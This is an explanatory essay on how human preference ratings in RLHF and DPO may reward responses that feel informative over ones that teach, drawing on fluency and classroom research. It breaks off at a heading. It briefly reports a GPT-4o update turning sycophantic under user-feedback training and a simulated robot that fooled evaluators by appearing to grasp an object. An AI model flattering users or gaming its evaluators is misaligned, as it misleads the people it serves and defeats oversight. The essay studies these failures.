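# Why human raters reward responses that seem informative rather than those that inform

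## What it means to inform, and how ratings become rewards

Companies that build AI language models train and rank them partly on human ratings. A rater, who may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user, reads two responses to the same question and picks the better one, usually right after reading. Many thousands of these choices shape what a model learns to write and where it ranks on public leaderboards. When the question calls for an explanation, the rater has to judge how much each response teaches with the text still on the screen, and so relies on apparent informativeness, meaning how much the response seems to teach. Ordinary rating does not check whether readers can use what they read the next day.

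Suppose someone asks a model why the Moon goes through phases. Response A has a friendly opening, short headings and a comparison to a ball lit by a lamp. Response B explains the geometry in a few dry sentences, then has the reader work out where the Sun must be when a half moon is overhead. Of 100 raters, 70 prefer A. Two groups of similar people then each read one of the responses and take the same test a day later, without the response to refer to. Readers of A average 55% and readers of B average 70%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how raters' preferences and readers' test scores can rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

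### Informing as a difference in later performance

A response informs readers if it leaves them able to answer or do something they could not before, once the response is no longer in front of them. Some readers of B would have done well on the Moon test anyway, so measuring whether B informed its readers requires a comparison group.

Research on machine-generated explanations has a formula for it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the effect of an explanation as a difference between two mean scores, and Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, restated it for two randomly drawn groups and used it in a human trial on diagnosing faulty circuits:

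explanatory effect = (mean score of people who studied the explanation) − (mean score of comparable people who studied only the examples)

In the 2025 version, both groups study their material briefly, then work through new cases without it. Taking the material away rules out copying, and using new cases makes it harder to pass by reciting. The formula doesn't specify how long the researchers wait, so a test five minutes later would satisfy it. The Moon example adds a one-day wait, so forgetting can also affect the result.

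If people who saw only a few examples of lunar phases would score 50%, then A has an effect of +5 points and B of +20. If they would score 60%, B's effect is +10 and A's is −5, which makes A harmful in the 2020 paper's terms. The gap between A and B is 15 points in both cases because both effects are measured from the same baseline. An experimenter can therefore rank two responses without a control group, but needs one to tell whether either response helped.

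In the 2020 experiments, people learned a game with the same underlying structure as noughts and crosses, and some received an explanation of a strategy that a program had learned. When the strategy was too complex for them to take in, they did significantly worse than those who learned on their own.

The result also depends on the readers and the test questions. An astronomer learns nothing from either Moon response, and readers of A might do better than readers of B on a vocabulary test but worse on a geometry test. To say that a response informs is therefore to make a claim about a particular group of readers and set of questions.

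### Four things that are easy to mistake for informing

Accuracy is a property of the text, so a fact-checker can assess it without testing any readers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, measured truthfulness separately from raters' preferences. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should contain nothing absent from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for the older GPT-3. In another test, the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" when unsure, and the newly trained models leaned towards truthful but uninformative answers. Such a reply would pass a truth check but teach the reader nothing. Accuracy still matters to informing, because a reader who believes a false explanation will answer questions that depend on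 it wrongly.

Persuasion changes what people believe or how sure they are. A reader can be persuaded of the common mistake that the Earth's shadow causes the phases of the Moon, and then confidently get most of the test wrong.

People like pleasant responses, and a thumbs-up button records what they like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users as an additional training signal. The small group of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Within days the company began withdrawing it because the model had become markedly sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and says the new signal probably contributed, along with other changes. In education, the gap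 between liking a response and learning from it can be less obvious. *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) reports overwhelmingly positive ratings for AI-written feedback but small learning gains, and notes that some of the praise may reflect social desirability, the wish to give the answer others want to hear.

A response can also be useful for finishing a task, which means it helps while the person has it at hand. Someone can paste in working code from a chatbot, finish the job, and be no better at writing that code the following week. Often that is all the person wanted, and the response isn't at fault. But a study that scores people while they can see the AI's answer measures assistance, and its results apply to informing only by analogy.

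### From choices to a reward

Most training on human judgment starts from pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. The main reason is practical. *Lecture 8*, from Lambert's course on training models with human feedback, notes that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers a response. An early one at Anthropic used an eight-point scale running from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other, but Lambert's *Preference Data* explains that the training process reduced these grades to a binary signal. The chosen response need not be good, or even correct, as long as the rater prefers it to the other one.

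To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))), so only the difference between the scores matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature." Arena also uses Bradley-Terry to convert users' votes into ratings of whole models for its public leaderboard, according to its *FAQ*.

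Raters cannot score every response a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to predict their choices. This is usually a language model with its last layer altered to output a single number. For each comparison, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.36 if that probability was 70%, and 1.20 if it was 30%. The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72% of the time, and those of other raters 70% of the time. The raters agreed with one another at a similar rate, about 73%.

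Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then uses the reward model as a stand-in for the raters. In the version Ouyang and colleagues describe, the model first learns from responses that people wrote. It then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model is less reliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. On the paper's main metric, which was again raters' preference, a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model outperformed GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. When the same kind of judgment both trains and grades a model, learning a consistent error in that judgment will look like improvement.

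Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It raises the probability of each chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger adjustments where the model currently has the order wrong. The reward is now implicit in how much more likely the trained model is to write a response than the starting model was. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. The two methods hardly differ for the present question, because DPO uses the same choices and, in its usual form, assumes the same Bradley-Terry formula.

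Developers reward other things besides preferences. OpenAI lists correctness, safety and conformity with its written specification among its signals, alongside whether users like the answers. In mathematics and programming, an automated checker can often judge an answer without a rater. Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, for example when judging which of two explanations is clearer. If so, ratings probably have the most influence in exactly the cases where a response is meant to inform.

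### What a 70/30 split records

If 70% of raters choose A over B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward advantage equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The formula fixes only this difference, so the scores for A and B could be 0.85 and 0, or 10.85 and 10.

How much this changes the model depends on a setting, usually written β, that controls the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution that RLHF and DPO share, training multiplies the odds of writing A over B by exp(0.85/β). If the starting model writes the two equally often, then with β at 1 the trained model writes A seven times for every three times it writes B. With β at 0.1, the odds become roughly 4,800 to 1. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it can turn a moderate majority among raters into a near-certainty in the model.

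This calculation doesn't use the test scores. If the scores were swapped, so that readers of A scored 70% and readers of B scored 55%, the reward advantage would still be 0.85. What readers learned can affect the reward only through the raters' choices, so raters must be able to notice it as they read. They may notice something else, such as processing fluency, which is how easy a text feels to read or follow.

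Developers do allow for rater error, but mainly for random error. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. In the Moon example, that correction raises A's advantage from 0.85 to about 0.96 because it treats some of the votes for B as slips. The correction helps when mistakes fall evenly on both sides, but if most raters make the same mistake, the formula counts the mistake as a preference.

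OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, from the same line of work, describes an early case of a shared mistake. A simulated robot was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human evaluators' judgments of short clips. Instead, it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the image to help evaluators judge depth. They could do this because the missing evidence was already in the scene. The evidence that an explanation has informed a reader is what the reader can do later, which the rater cannot see.

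### A weak claim and a strong claim

An expressed preference is one that people state through a rating or a choice. An observed preference is a ranking inferred from how well people did after using each response. In the Moon example, the expressed preference is for A and the observed preference is for B.

The weak claim is that ratings barely track how much a response informs, so across many pairs of responses, the one raters prefer would inform more only about half the time. Training on ratings would then produce explanations that please raters more and teach about as well as before. The strong claim is that raters tend to prefer the response that informs less, so the preferred response would do worse on the later test in clearly more than half of pairs. In that case, training on ratings would make explanations teach worse.

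A single reversal cannot distinguish between the claims. If ratings had no connection with informing, about half of all pairs would still be reversals like the Moon example, so anyone searching for them would find plenty. A small sample is hardly better, because with 20 pairs and no connection, 13 or more reversals would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Evidence for the strong claim has to be a tendency across many pairs, or an experiment in which changing one feature of a response raises ratings but lowers later scores.

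*A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) is evidence for something like the weak claim. In that study, 126 people answered questions with the help of AI-written plans. Their preferences predicted the more helpful of two plans with an accuracy below 0.63, compared with 0.5 for chance. Preferences were therefore a poor signal, but they did not tend to favor the less helpful plan. The study measured help with a task while the plan was at hand, so it bears on informing only indirectly.

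## How ease of reading becomes a feeling of having learned

In the Moon example, a rater who gets through response A without having to stop may conclude that it teaches a lot. Psychologists have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly with word lists and short texts. When a text is easy to process, the reader notices the ease but not its cause, and takes the ease as a sign that the text is true, that it is well made, or that its content will be easy to remember.

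### Where the ease comes from

Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, distinguish several kinds of processing fluency, or ease of processing, and cite a classification in a 2009 review by the psychologists Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer. High contrast and a legible font make words easy to see. Headings prepare readers for what is coming and make it easier to store in memory. A coherent explanation, or a picture that matches the text, is easier to fit with what readers already know, and practice makes facts easier to recall. Response A, with its headings and its ball and lamp, would probably feel easier to process than Response B in at least two of these ways.

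The reader's own state also affects how easy thinking feels. Schwarz (2021) notes that sleep deprivation and multitasking slow thinking and make it feel harder. Even furrowing one's brow makes it seem harder to recall examples, come up with arguments or recognize names. Alter and Oppenheimer's central point, which Schwarz shares, is that these different sources of ease or difficulty have much the same effect on judgment. A legible font and a clear argument produce similar feelings, so a reader can't tell from the feeling alone which one caused it.

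A well-known experiment from 1991 shows that how easily people recall something can affect their judgment more than what they recall. The researchers asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had behaved assertively, and then to judge how assertive they were. Six examples come to mind more easily than twelve. Reber and Greifeneder report that people asked for six rated themselves as more assertive than people asked for twelve, even though the second group had searched for twice as many examples.

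In other experiments in their review, people more often judged a statement to be true when its text stood out clearly from the background, and they liked things better when they could see them easily. They also expected a recipe to take longer to cook when its font was hard to read.

People need some idea of what ease means before they can draw a conclusion about truth or learning from it. *The Malleable Meaning of Subjective Ease* reports two experiments that manipulated this idea. People's attitudes moved towards whatever thoughts had come easily when the researchers described ease as good, and the effect reversed when they described it as bad. Reber and Greifeneder also discuss a more direct route, in which ease simply feels pleasant. A rater could therefore choose one response because it seemed to teach more or just because it was nicer to read, and the vote would look the same in either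 case.

### Judging one's own learning

A judgment of learning is a person's estimate of how much they have learned or will remember. In a typical experiment, people study pairs of words and, after each pair, estimate the chance that they will recall the second word when they see the first. They then take a recall test, and the researchers compare the estimates with the results.

Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, argues that people infer how strong a memory is from cues rather than sensing it directly. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as whether the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues come from the conditions of study, such as how often a person has seen the pair. Mnemonic cues are internal experiences, such as how familiar an item feels or how easily it comes to mind, and they include processing fluency. People may reason consciously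 from intrinsic and extrinsic cues, for instance by telling themselves that they have seen a pair twice and so ought to know it, but mnemonic cues generally influence their judgments without such reasoning.

People do not seem to sense the strength of their memories directly, because their predictions of what they will recall do not reliably rise and fall with it. In Koriat's four experiments, repeating the material or showing it for longer improved recall more than it raised predictions. He also describes a study by Carroll and colleagues in which people practiced unrelated word pairs until they had recalled them eight times and related pairs until they had recalled them only twice. They later remembered the unrelated pairs better, although they had predicted the opposite.

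Koriat, Bjork and colleagues (2004) distinguish judgments based on the experience of processing an item from judgments based on a person's theories about memory. Every adult believes that people forget, but that belief often plays no part in the judgment. In their experiments, people made the same predictions whether they expected the test immediately, a day later or a week later. Those expecting it a week later predicted they would recall over 50% of the items but recalled less than 20%. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023) report in their review, *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, that even a delay of a year made no difference to predictions. Predictions changed only when the question used the word "forgetting." A rater asked which of two responses is better isn't reminded about forgetting.

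### When ease is a good guide

Whether a cue misleads depends on how closely it is tied to later performance. Ease often is closely tied to it. People find it easy to read about what they already understand, and Koriat (2008), in *Easy comes, easy goes*, notes that answers that come to mind faster are more likely to be correct. A reader who moves easily through an explanation of the Moon's phases may do so because the explanation is making sense. A meta-analysis that Fraundorf and colleagues cite puts the correlation between immediate judgments of learning and later performance at 0.42, which is moderate but a long way from zero. (Judgments that people make after a delay do better.)

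Decision researchers defend a narrower rule, which they call the fluency heuristic. When people recognize two options but recognize one faster, they infer from that speed alone that it has the higher value on whatever they are judging. For example, someone who has heard of two foreign cities and is asked which is larger picks the name they recognized faster. The rule tends to work because large cities are in the news more often, and frequent encounters speed up recognition. Other psychologists use "fluency" far more broadly, for any kind of ease and any judgment people draw from it. This broader use covers the inference from easy reading to good learning, which Fraundorf and colleagues call the ease-of-processing heuristic.

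The correlation of 0.42 probably overstates how well raters can compare two explanations of the same thing. In memory experiments, much of the difference between items lies in the material itself, since some word pairs are easier than others, and people are good at noticing that. The two Moon responses cover the same material but differ in how they present it and in what the reader has to do. These differences are closer to the conditions of study, which people tend to discount in their predictions. However, Koriat cites evidence that people take study conditions into account only when they experience more than one of them, so seeing both responses side by side may help raters a little.

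### When the ease comes from somewhere else

Ease of processing is a misleading cue to learning when something makes a text easier to process but no easier to remember. Fraundorf and colleagues review experiments in which people predicted better memory for words that were larger, louder or visually clearer, but none of these features improved memory. In another study, people who searched for information online felt better able to retain it when the web pages loaded faster.

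Psychologists disagree about how much ease of reading contributes to these errors in predicting memory. Some people may believe that large type is more memorable and base their predictions on that belief, without finding the type any easier to read. Fraundorf and colleagues conclude that ease accounts for at least some of the errors, because it affects predictions even where people have no belief they could put into words. For rating, the distinction matters mainly for fixing the problem. Teaching can correct a false belief, but telling people that ease is misleading and asking them to ignore it has worked only partly.

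In some cases, greater ease goes with worse memory, even though people expect the reverse. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz had people answer general knowledge questions and predict whether they would remember their answers. The faster an answer came, the more confident people were of recalling it. Reber and Greifeneder report that the next day, people best recalled the answers they had been least confident of recalling.

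A different problem arises when people judge their learning with both the question and the answer in view. Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, point out that a test provides only the question. Their second experiment used word pairs that are associated more strongly in one direction than the other. "Kittens" makes most people think of "cats," but the reverse is rare. Twenty students studied pairs in both directions for five seconds each and predicted their recall. The test began about a minute after they finished.

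| Type of pair | Predicted recall | Actual recall |
|---|---|---|
| First word readily suggests the second | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| Second word readily suggests the first | 75.7% | 60.3% |
| Unrelated words | 37.3% | 24.3% |

With both words on the screen, "cats" and "kittens" seem equally well connected in either order. The order matters only when the student sees "cats" and has to recall "kittens". Koriat and Bjork stress that seeing the answer does not always cause overconfidence, since predictions for the first type of pair were almost exactly right. Overconfidence arises when the answer reveals a connection that the question alone would not bring to mind. Explanations may often do this. Once a reader has seen that a half moon means the Sun lies at a right angle to the Moon, the step looks obvious, but a test question about a half moon overhead will not supply it.

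Raters who already know the subject may face a worse version of this problem, because they have to judge how well a response would inform someone who doesn't. Koriat and Bjork recount an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of a familiar song and estimated how often listeners would identify it. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, guessed 50% on average, but listeners identified the song less than 3% of the time.

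### The illusion of explanatory depth

Predicting whether one will recall a word is much simpler than judging whether one understands how something works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied judgments of understanding in 2002, using a procedure that Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, trying to link each step causally to the next. Finally, they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

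Across several versions of the procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell by 0.49 standard deviations, calculated from two of their studies. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random rating from before the attempt would be higher than a random rating from after it about 64% of the time. Later researchers have found the illusion in children, in experts, and in people's understanding of policy proposals.

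A general loss of confidence after a demanding test would not explain why the overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. A better objection is that participants may have changed what they were rating. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* observes that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how radio waves carry the sound. If participants first rated how well they could use a zipper and later how well they could explain one, their ratings would fall even if both were accurate. The training on the scale should have reduced this confusion but may not have removed it.

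It is also unclear how much fluency contributes to the illusion of understanding. Reber and Greifeneder suggest that people easily imagine what a device does and take this ease as a sign that they know how it works. The traditional explanation is that people mistake a rough idea of something's causal structure for knowledge of the details. Gaviria and Corredor suspected that people also overrate their knowledge of things they feel they ought to know. In their experiment, which asked 255 students about national history, neither this social pressure nor having to remember other things while giving ratings directly affected the illusion.

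Rozenblit and Keil mostly asked about familiar objects, and participants hadn't just read about them when they gave their first ratings, so applying the result to AI explanations takes an extra step. The timing is similar, though, because a rater normally judges an explanation without having tried to reproduce it, and the study's participants were most overconfident before they had tried to explain the objects.

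### What a feeling of understanding is worth as evidence

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002), the philosopher J. D. Trout argued that the satisfying sense of having understood something often comes from overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to think one could have predicted an outcome once one knows it. He concluded that the feeling is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good, since a false explanation can produce it too. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) starts from Keil's experiments to argue that how well people think they understand something often differs from how well they do, and urges philosophers to take seriously the possibility that scientists have the same problem.

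How weak the feeling of understanding is as evidence of understanding depends on how common the feeling is among people who have understood compared with people who haven't. Suppose half the readers of an explanation understand it, and 90% of them feel that they do. If 60% of the other readers feel the same, then someone who feels they understand has a 60% chance of being right (0.45 out of 0.75), only slightly better than the 50% chance for readers overall. If only 10% of the others have the feeling, the chance is 90%. These figures are invented, and the laboratory results can't supply the real ones for AI explanations. Reber and Greifeneder think a related feeling, that one knows an answer one can't quite recall, is right more often than the literature suggests, because researchers design their experiments to bring out the mistakes.

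C. Thi Nguyen, in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), gives a reason to expect the feeling of having learned to be less reliable when other people stand to gain from producing it. Nobody has time to investigate everything, so people need a signal that they can stop, and Nguyen argues that a sense of clarity serves as that signal. Anyone who can produce it artificially can get people to stop before they notice what is wrong. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which offer a satisfying explanation of everything at once, and institutional metrics, which make complicated values look simple. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, include the same effect in their definition of the illusion, which covers the learner's mistaken belief that they need no further instruction.

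Nguyen is mostly concerned with people who manipulate others, but the argument seems to need only a process that favors texts because they feel clear. Ratings could do that without anyone intending it. Ease of reading might be a decent guide to learning in ordinary textbooks but a worse one in the output of a model rewarded for being easy to read.

### Does harder reading teach more?

Ease can produce a false sense of learning, and two experiments with fonts popularized the idea that difficulty might produce real learning. In 2007 Alter and colleagues gave people problems that invite a quick but wrong answer, and people solved more of them when the font was hard to read. In 2011 Diemand-Yauman, Oppenheimer and Vaughan found that people learned more from text in a less readable font. *The Benefits of Cognitive Disfluency*, a review written while the idea was popular, proposes that difficulty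 prompts people to process information more carefully and deeply. Cognitive load theory, an account of how limited working memory constrains learning, predicts that hard-to-read text impairs learning, because the effort used to decipher letters is not available for the content.

The font results have not held up well. Reber and Greifeneder report that one later paper replicated the 2007 finding only in selected samples, and that another, which Fraundorf and colleagues classify as a meta-analysis, did not replicate it at all. Reber and Greifeneder do cite experiments that support the general idea by other means. For the 2011 finding, they cite one successful replication, from 2014, but also a later paper by Rummer and colleagues that found no benefit.

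A more recent positive result shows how fragile such evidence can be. Lai and Zhang (2021), in *The Influence of Signaling on the Disfluency Effect in Multimedia Learning*, had 64 students read five pages on how lightning forms, in either clear or degraded text. Half of the students in each condition also had the important parts highlighted in color. On questions that required applying the ideas, with a maximum score of eight, students without highlighting averaged 2.66 with degraded text and 1.50 with clear text. With highlighting, the averages were 2.69 and 2.72. The whole advantage of hard-to-read text comes from the low scores of one group, the 16 students who read clear text without highlighting. Degrading the text did not significantly affect recall, and on average its readers reported no more mental effort than the others, which fits poorly with the theory that difficulty works by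 making people try harder. Clear text did not significantly raise judgments of learning, so the study does not support the illusion of ease either.

Some difficulties help people learn. Fraundorf and colleagues cite evidence that people remember material better when they have to produce part of it themselves, for example by filling in a blank, than when they only read it, even though they judge that they have learned it less well. The benefit comes from what the learner does, and the sense of difficulty is a by-product. An illegible font adds difficulty without adding useful work. Reber and Greifeneder similarly distinguish effort that goes into the ideas from effort that distracts from them.

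Ease can therefore mislead people about how much they have learned without reducing what they learn. If a developer gave response B larger type and a cleaner layout, raters might like it more while its readers did just as well on the test as before. That would fit the weak claim, that ratings barely track how much a response informs. The strong claim requires a change that makes a response easier and also removes something readers were learning from. Deleting the exercise in which readers work out where the Sun must be would probably do both.

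## What education experiments found when they tested the feeling of learning

In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues taught physics classes at Harvard the same lesson with and without practice exercises, then compared how much students felt they had learned with how well they did on a test.

### The same physics with and without the practice

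The experiment involved 149 students over two semesters of an introductory mechanics course. In week 12, the researchers randomly divided each semester's students into two groups for two consecutive class meetings. At the first meeting, on static equilibrium, one group had active instruction and the other had a polished lecture. At the second, on fluids, the groups swapped methods but kept their instructors, so each instructor taught both ways.

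Both classes used the same slides, handouts and solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved the sample problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around asking questions, and then they received the same full solution. The instructor still spent about half of the active class explaining.

At the end of each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. Its author wrote the questions from a list of learning objectives without seeing the lesson materials, and the instructors had not seen the test.

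Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures followed bell curves, a random student from the active class would outscore a random student from the lecture about 63% of the time, but about 65% of the time would report a weaker feeling of learning. The researchers combined four statements to measure this feeling, some of them about enjoyment and the instructor, but the result was nearly the same when they used only the statement about learning a great deal.

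Deslauriers and colleagues offer three explanations. Students mistake the ease of following a smooth lecture for learning. Novices lack the knowledge to judge their own progress. Students new to active classes may take confusion and effort as signs of poor learning. In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 described the active classes as disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 mentioned frustration or confusion. All but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow.

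The statistical evidence for the first explanation is weaker than it looks. Students who agreed that the instructor was effective at teaching reported a feeling of learning about half a standard deviation higher, and once the researchers took this into account, the teaching method no longer made a significant difference. They treat agreement with that statement as a measure of fluency because students in interviews took it to mean clarity, organization and flow. But calling an instructor effective is similar to saying that one learned a lot, so the two answers would probably correlate whatever the cause. The second explanation has modest support, since feelings of learning correlated more strongly with test scores among students who already knew more physics.

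### Medical students preferred the active class

*Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) used almost the same design with 146 second-year medical students in Texas. The topics were hypertension and reading electrocardiograms. In both versions, an instructor presented clinical cases with multiple-choice questions. In the active version, teams of four to six students had a minute or two to discuss each question before hearing the answer.

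The active class again produced better scores, by 0.27 standard deviations. This time students also felt they had learned more from it, by 0.56 standard deviations, which is as large as the Harvard effect but in the opposite direction.

The trial doesn't establish why the results differ. These students had already done team-based learning in their first year, so the third Harvard explanation, unfamiliarity, would apply to them less. The work was probably also less frustrating, since discussing a multiple-choice question for two minutes is easier than attempting a physics problem without knowing how to solve it.

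Most of the gain in scores came from students with below-average grades. The active class raised the better students' feeling of learning by 0.48 standard deviations but their test scores by only 0.05, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Their feeling of having learned more was therefore mostly unfounded, even though the active class was better overall.

Evidence from ordinary courses is thinner but closer to the Harvard result. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* surveyed students and found that 67.5% of those in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. Students were not randomly assigned to these classes, so other differences between the courses may explain the gap. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen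 and Baughman, 2016) randomized tutorial groups, but only 39 students completed the questionnaire. Students who took part in an experiment and analyzed their own class's data knew more and felt more confident than those who were told about the experiment and given ready-made data, but they did not rate the workshop more highly.

### One script, two deliveries

Active classes differ from lectures both in what students do and in how easy they are to follow. To isolate the effect of ease, psychologists have kept a lecture's words the same and changed only the delivery. Shana Carpenter and three colleagues began this line of research in 2013 with *Appearances can be deceiving*. They filmed an instructor twice as she gave the same explanation of a scientific concept, which lasted about a minute. In one video she faced the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other she hunched over a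 desk, read from notes, stumbled and paused awkwardly.

Students rated the fluent instructor 4.2 out of 5 on average and the halting one 1.5. Those who saw the fluent version predicted that they would recall about twice as much as they did, while the other group's predictions were fairly accurate. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they remembered. In a second experiment, students could study a written script after the video, and the fluent delivery did not significantly change how long they studied. This is some evidence against the worry, from Nguyen's account of clarity, that people who feel they have understood will stop too soon.

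A minute is very short for a lecture, and an audience might well lose interest in a halting speaker if the lecture were longer. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a 22-minute animated lecture on signal detection theory, a way of analyzing how well people tell signals from noise. The instructor was never visible, and only her voice differed between the versions. The researchers ran the experiment three times, with a longer wait before the test each time.

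| Wait before the test | Predicted score, fluent | Predicted score, halting | Actual score, fluent | Actual score, halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a minute | 62% | 62% | 66% | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 44% | 48% | 56% | 62% |
| One day | 63% | 57% | 60% | 52% |

Actual scores differed by a statistically significant amount only in the last of the three experiments, where students scored 60% after the fluent lecture and 52% after the other. Predicted scores did not differ significantly in any of them. Students still rated the fluent instructor as more effective in all three, by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations.

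Students rated the fluent instructor much more highly but did not expect to score higher after the fluent lecture. When Carpenter and colleagues asked students in the third experiment how they had made their predictions, most said they had considered the material and their own ability to learn. Students who based their predictions heavily on the instructor were overconfident after the fluent lecture but not after the halting one. This result needs more support than the others because it comes from only 33 students across both groups.

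Other experiments mostly agree that a fluent delivery improves ratings and that its effect on learning is small or absent:

- Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, used a 31-minute lecture. Students estimated that they had learned more from the fluent version, but test scores did not differ either immediately or a day later.
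- In *Effects of lecture fluency and instructor experience on students' judgments of learning* (2020), fluency again raised students' estimates of their learning but not their scores. Telling them that the instructor was experienced or inexperienced had no significant effect. The fluent lecture did make students more interested in the material and more willing to attend class, which could help them learn over a whole course.
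- Witherby and Carpenter, in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students’ Online Learning*, had students watch the 22-minute lecture on their own computers. They felt that they had learned more from the fluent version, but neither their predictions nor their scores were significantly higher. Making the slides harder to see changed neither the scores nor how much students felt they had learned.
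- Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020), in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, set out to replicate the 2013 result. Over three experiments, students generally expected to remember more from the fluent lecturer, and they did remember more.

In the first online experiment by Witherby and Carpenter, students averaged 60.6% after the fluent lecture and 54.4% after the halting one. With 112 students, this difference wasn't statistically significant, but the effect could still be sizable. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points in favor of the halting lecture to about 15 points in favor of the fluent one. Together with the one-day result in the table and the findings of Wilford and colleagues, this makes it plausible that fluent delivery helps learning a little, and none of these experiments found that it significantly hurt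 learning.

### An expressive instructor and a lower score

Researchers have worried since the 1970s that an entertaining teacher can win good ratings without teaching anything. Carpenter and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration, from 1973, in which a Hollywood actor introduced as Dr. Myron L. Fox lectured medical educators on mathematical game theory. He knew nothing about the subject, and the researchers had told him to fill the hour with jokes, vague references and contradictions. More than 90% of the audience found the lecture interesting and well organized. The experiment had no comparison lecture and little content to test, so it shows only that audiences can praise a lecture highly when there is almost nothing to learn from it.

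*Instructors’ expressive nonverbal behavior hinders learning when learners’ prior knowledge is low* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared two videos of a lesson on the classification of vertebrates, both recorded by the same teacher. In one she smiled, looked at the camera, pointed to the slides and varied her voice. In the other she kept a serious face, used no gestures and spoke in a monotone. The researchers showed the videos to 227 sixth-graders at a rural school in China and tested them straight afterwards.

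Pupils who saw the expressive teacher enjoyed the lesson more, were more satisfied with it and thought the content was easier. But they scored 12.60 out of 18 on average, against 16.04 for those who saw the expressionless teacher. The researchers suggest that the teacher's movements distracted pupils from the material, which would matter most for children who knew little about it. They did not track where pupils looked, so they couldn't check this.

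The difference in scores is very large, but the experiment's design calls for caution. The researchers assigned whole classes to each video, three to each version, but analyzed the pupils as if each had been assigned separately. If one class had a better biology teacher, that could account for some of the difference. In a second experiment, at an urban school, pupils were again more satisfied with the expressive teacher, but the average scores were 17.51 and 17.57 out of 18. Wang and colleagues attribute the missing effect to these pupils' greater prior knowledge, but with averages so close to the maximum, the test could hardly have detected a difference. The standard deviations reported for those scores are also impossibly large for such high averages on an 18-point test, so some of the figures must be wrong. The first experiment is evidence that pupils can learn less from a delivery they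 like better, but it needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

### A wrong explanation that feels right

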